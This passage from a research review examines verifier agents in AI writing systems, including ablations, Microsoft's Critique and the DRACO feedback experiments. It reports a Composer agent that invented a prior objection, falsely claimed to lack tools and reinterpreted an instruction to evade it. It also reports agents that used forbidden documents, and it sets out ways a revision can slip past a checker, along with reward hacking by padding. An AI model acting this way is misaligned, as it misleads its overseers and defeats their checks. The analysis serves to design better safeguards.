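The Composer may also have had access to a text that praised agents for refusing. In a draft of the paper dated 1 February 2026, Waites presents an older case of honest refusal as evidence that the design works. A note on that draft says it was later used as a reference document for a writing task that failed because the source material was inadequate, which sounds like the same project.

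Waites acknowledges this influence and points to the older case as one without it. There, the task was to correct a sentence about whether the Concierge, the agent that talks to users, remembers a conversation within a session. The Composer made the correction and the Checker, as the Corroborator was then called, approved it. But the work continued, and the next three drafts were evasions:

1. The Composer cited an earlier objection from the Checker, which had never made one.
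2. It claimed to have no tools for verifying the point, although it had already used them.
3. It reinterpreted a technical term so that the instruction no longer applied.

The Checker rejected all three. It approved the fifth draft, in which the Composer reported that the code seemed to contradict the correction and asked whether the instruction reflected the real design.

These verdicts are inconsistent. The Checker first approved the statement that the Concierge remembers the conversation, then approved a draft reporting that the code shows no such memory, and the same code can't support both. According to the draft paper, the last verdict rewarded integrity, which may be worth rewarding but is not what a factual gate measures. A request for clarification also passed in this case, but one in the literature task was marked FABRICATED.

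Memory did help the verifier in the older case. The Checker recognised the invented objection and the false excuse because it had a record of the earlier rounds, which a verifier that starts each check in a fresh context would lack. A system could combine the advantages of memory and a fresh context by storing past verdicts and tool use in a log that a fresh verifier can open like any other source.

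### The experiments Waites proposes

In an ablation, researchers run a system with and without one component, keeping everything else the same, to find out what that component contributes. Waites proposes a similar test that would compare the engine with a single agent, and with separate agents that rely on instructions to keep them out of certain documents. If the engine's enforced boundaries matter, it should catch more fabrications and produce better documents than either alternative.

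Some informal evidence already suggests that instructions are not enough. An early prototype of the engine wrote CVs and cover letters, and its agents could see documents that their instructions told them not to use. However strongly Waites worded the instructions, the agents often used the documents anyway, so the engine now withholds the function for opening them.

Waites also wants to repeat the work with models from other families, including GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, and to try the design on tasks other than writing documents. The whole programme would take about two person-years, plus the cost of running the models.

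The list omits the simplest ablation, removing the Corroborator and leaving the rest of the engine unchanged. It also relies too much on rejection rates. Waites predicts that a rate of about 52 per cent will recur with other models of similar ability, but a generator that invents less should have fewer drafts rejected, so a lower rate could mean the drafts have improved. For any of these comparisons, people would need to check a sample of drafts against the sources.

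Waites has published the engine's drafts, verdicts and logs, so a reader could learn much about its revisions without a new experiment. For each claim the Corroborator rejected, the reader could record whether the next draft corrected, weakened, deleted or repeated it. That would show how much of the engine's progress came from correcting errors.

### Microsoft's Critique

Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a company's files and writes reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced *Critique*, a feature that adds a second model to review drafts. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the report and Claude then makes a second pass over it. Microsoft published a comparison of Researcher with and without Critique.

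Claude checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report is complete and whether citations support its key claims. It then produces an improved report itself. Critique therefore works more like an editor than a pass/fail test, and the announcement describes no further check on what Claude adds.

Microsoft tested Critique on the 100 research tasks in *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which came from real requests to Perplexity's research tool. Experts wrote about 39 weighted criteria for each task, with negative weights for faults, and a model judges whether a report meets each one. A report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, as a percentage of the total positive weight.

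Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Perplexity's system scored 50.4 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, so Researcher scored about 57.4. Absolute scores depend heavily on the judge, since the same Perplexity system scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

A lead over another company's product can't show what the reviewer contributed, because the two products also differ in their search tools, instructions, models and spending on each report. In *DRACO*, with GPT-5.2 judging, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.7 with standard search and coding tools and 50.4 in Perplexity's product. The surrounding software made a difference of 7.7 points, which is more than Researcher's lead over Perplexity.

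The better comparison is between Researcher with Critique and Researcher running on a single model without it. According to gauravanand, Critique added 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. Breadth and depth improved the most of the four categories, so if the category scores use the same scale as the total, Critique probably accounts for about 3 points of Researcher's 7-point lead over Perplexity's system. The lead without Critique would then have been about 4 points.

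Even this comparison doesn't show that the reviewer has to be a different model. Critique adds both a second pass and a second company's model, and a second pass by GPT might have produced some of the same gain. Microsoft would need to test that version too to separate the two effects.

DRACO is also a weak test of whether a reviewer removes fabrications. On average, 20.1 of the 20.5 factual criteria for each task reward a report for a correct fact, and only 0.4 penalise a false one. A report could include an invented survey that the experts had not anticipated and lose no points for factual accuracy. The 2.58-point gain therefore mostly reflects expected facts that Critique helped supply or correct.

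### Revision with and without feedback

Singh's system for confidential documents has a proper ablation of its checker. AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a text agrees with its sources, fell when Singh removed the checker and the revisions it triggers:

| Documents | With the checker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Literary | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Financial | 78.5 | 74.2 |
| Legal | 78.3 | 73.7 |

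This is direct evidence that checking and revising can make a text more faithful to its sources, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The checker and the measure both rely on models that compare passages of text, so a revision that passes the checker may score well on the measure for the wrong reason. The checker also searches for new evidence when a section fails, which may have helped as much as the rejection did. The reviser may remove or weaken claims, which makes a section easier to support, and Singh did not measure how much information the revisions removed.

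Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again. Three models wrote reports on 50 of the DRACO tasks. Each model then revised its first report separately under two conditions. In one, it had to find the faults itself. In the other, it received advice on gaps in its research, such as relying on summaries where it needed official filings. A second round of advice followed. The table gives the DRACO scores.

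| Model | First report | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback | After a second round of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Without feedback, the models searched more but improved little, because they lost about as much as they gained. DeepSeek's revised reports met 199 criteria that the first reports had missed, and failed 198 that the first reports had met. One round of feedback raised the scores by 8 to 15 points.

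The second round of revision helped DeepSeek and hurt GPT-4.1, whose reports met 219 new criteria but no longer met 281 old ones. The software had the models rewrite the whole report every time. GPT-4.1 kept only 27 per cent of its citations from one version to the next, while DeepSeek kept 54 per cent. GPT-4.1 also stopped meeting 24 per cent of the criteria it had already met, compared with 9 per cent for DeepSeek. For both GPT models, the second round mainly improved reports that were still poor.

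Feedback can also fail when the model can't get the evidence it needs. In a financial task, GPT-4.1 was advised to use a company's quarterly filings. It found some of the figures but marked an essential one as unavailable, which spoiled every calculation that depended on it. It also replaced a correct figure with a wrong one, and the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

The feedback in this experiment was better than most verifiers could offer, because it came from a model that had information on which of the experts' criteria each report had met. The researchers then scored the revisions on the same criteria. For both reasons, the gains are probably larger than a writing system would get from checking against sources alone. The losses are easier to avoid, because a system can instruct the generator to change only the sentences that failed, as Singh's does.

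### How a revision can get round the check

Suppose the Corroborator rejects the sentence "Sunday opening brought in 6,000 extra visits" in a draft about the invented library. The Composer could repair it honestly by writing "Visits rose by 6,000 in the year Sunday opening began." But it can also get the draft through with changes that leave the reader no better informed, or worse informed.

The Composer can get a draft to pass by making a claim vaguer. A verifier would find it hard to dispute "Sunday opening may have played a part in the library's growing popularity", but the annual report provides no more evidence of a causal link than before. Hedging is sometimes justified, since "may" is the right word when the evidence is mixed. A useful test is to ask what evidence would contradict the new sentence. If none would, the Composer has dropped the claim but still leaves readers with the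 same impression.

Deleting the sentence would let the draft pass, but the reader would lose the supported claim that visits rose by 6,000. A verifier that sees only the new draft won't detect the omission.

Revising a draft until it passes can reshape the claim to match a passage in the source. The sentence "The library began opening on Sundays in March 2024 and had 46,000 visits that year" follows the annual report almost word for word, but it does not answer a user who asked whether Sunday opening had worked. Under a heading such as "The success of Sunday opening", it would suggest the conclusion the Corroborator had just rejected.

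Or the Composer can simply try again. If a verifier misses a share m of unsupported claims and its checks are independent, the probability that it lets a particular claim through at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Attempts | Miss rate 18% | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | 55% | 19% | 4% |
| 10 | 86% | 40% | 10% |

At a miss rate of 18 per cent, roughly the estimate for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, an unsupported claim has a 55 per cent chance of passing at least once in four attempts. To keep that chance to 18 per cent, the verifier could miss only 4.8 per cent of such claims at each attempt. Four attempts is not unusual. In the 167 engine projects with verdicts, the Corroborator checked an average of 4.4 documents per project and rejected 2.3 of them. Nobody has measured the Corroborator's miss rate.

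Real checks are not independent, so resubmitting a sentence unchanged should succeed less often than the table implies. But the Composer usually revises the sentence first, using the reason the last version failed, so it may find wording that the verifier accepts sooner than it would by chance.

If the Critic asks for changes and the system checks the whole draft again, an unsupported claim that passed the first time has to get past the verifier again. With independent checks and a miss rate of 18 per cent, it would pass three in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time. A system that keeps its earlier verdicts on unchanged sentences raises fewer false alarms, but any unsupported claim it has missed stays approved unless its sentence changes. A reasonable compromise is to keep the verdicts on claims that passed at the first attempt and recheck those that passed only after a rejection.

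The verifier should also have a record of which claims have failed before. It could then require new evidence for those claims, such as a passage the Composer had not cited earlier, and reject any that have only been reworded.

### Rewards that models learn to game

Training repeats this cycle of revising and checking many thousands of times, so researchers have measured its effects. When the reward depends only on how well the evidence supports an answer, a model can learn to say less, as the small models trained by Wang and colleagues did. Adding a reward for detail can teach the model to pad its answers.

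*Learning to Reason for Factuality* measured this by comparing the trained models' answers with the original model's. A preference of 50 per cent would mean the two were equally good.

| Reward used in training | How often the judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Two versions with no reward for relevance | 43.5% and 36.9% |
| Factual precision and relevance | 54.4% |
| The same, with more emphasis on detail | 45.7% |

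In the version that did worst, the model padded its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, which made the answers seem accurate and detailed. Rewarding relevance largely solved the problem. Precision then rose by 23.1 percentage points and the level of detail by 23 per cent, and the judge preferred the trained model slightly more often than the original. More emphasis on detail brought some of the padding back.

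Other researchers have used similar safeguards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes adding terms for detail and relevance to a factuality reward so that the model does not settle for very short answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared in advance with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. Each term blocks one way of gaming the others, but the weights still have to be balanced, as the return of padding shows.

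In the Perseverance Composition Engine, the Critic can resist padding and vagueness, but without the sources it cannot tell when the Composer has dropped a finding they support. The Corroborator could catch this by comparing each revision with the previous draft, listing the claims that were removed or weakened, and checking the original versions against the sources. It could then ask the Composer to restore the rise of 6,000 visits but leave out the claim about its cause.
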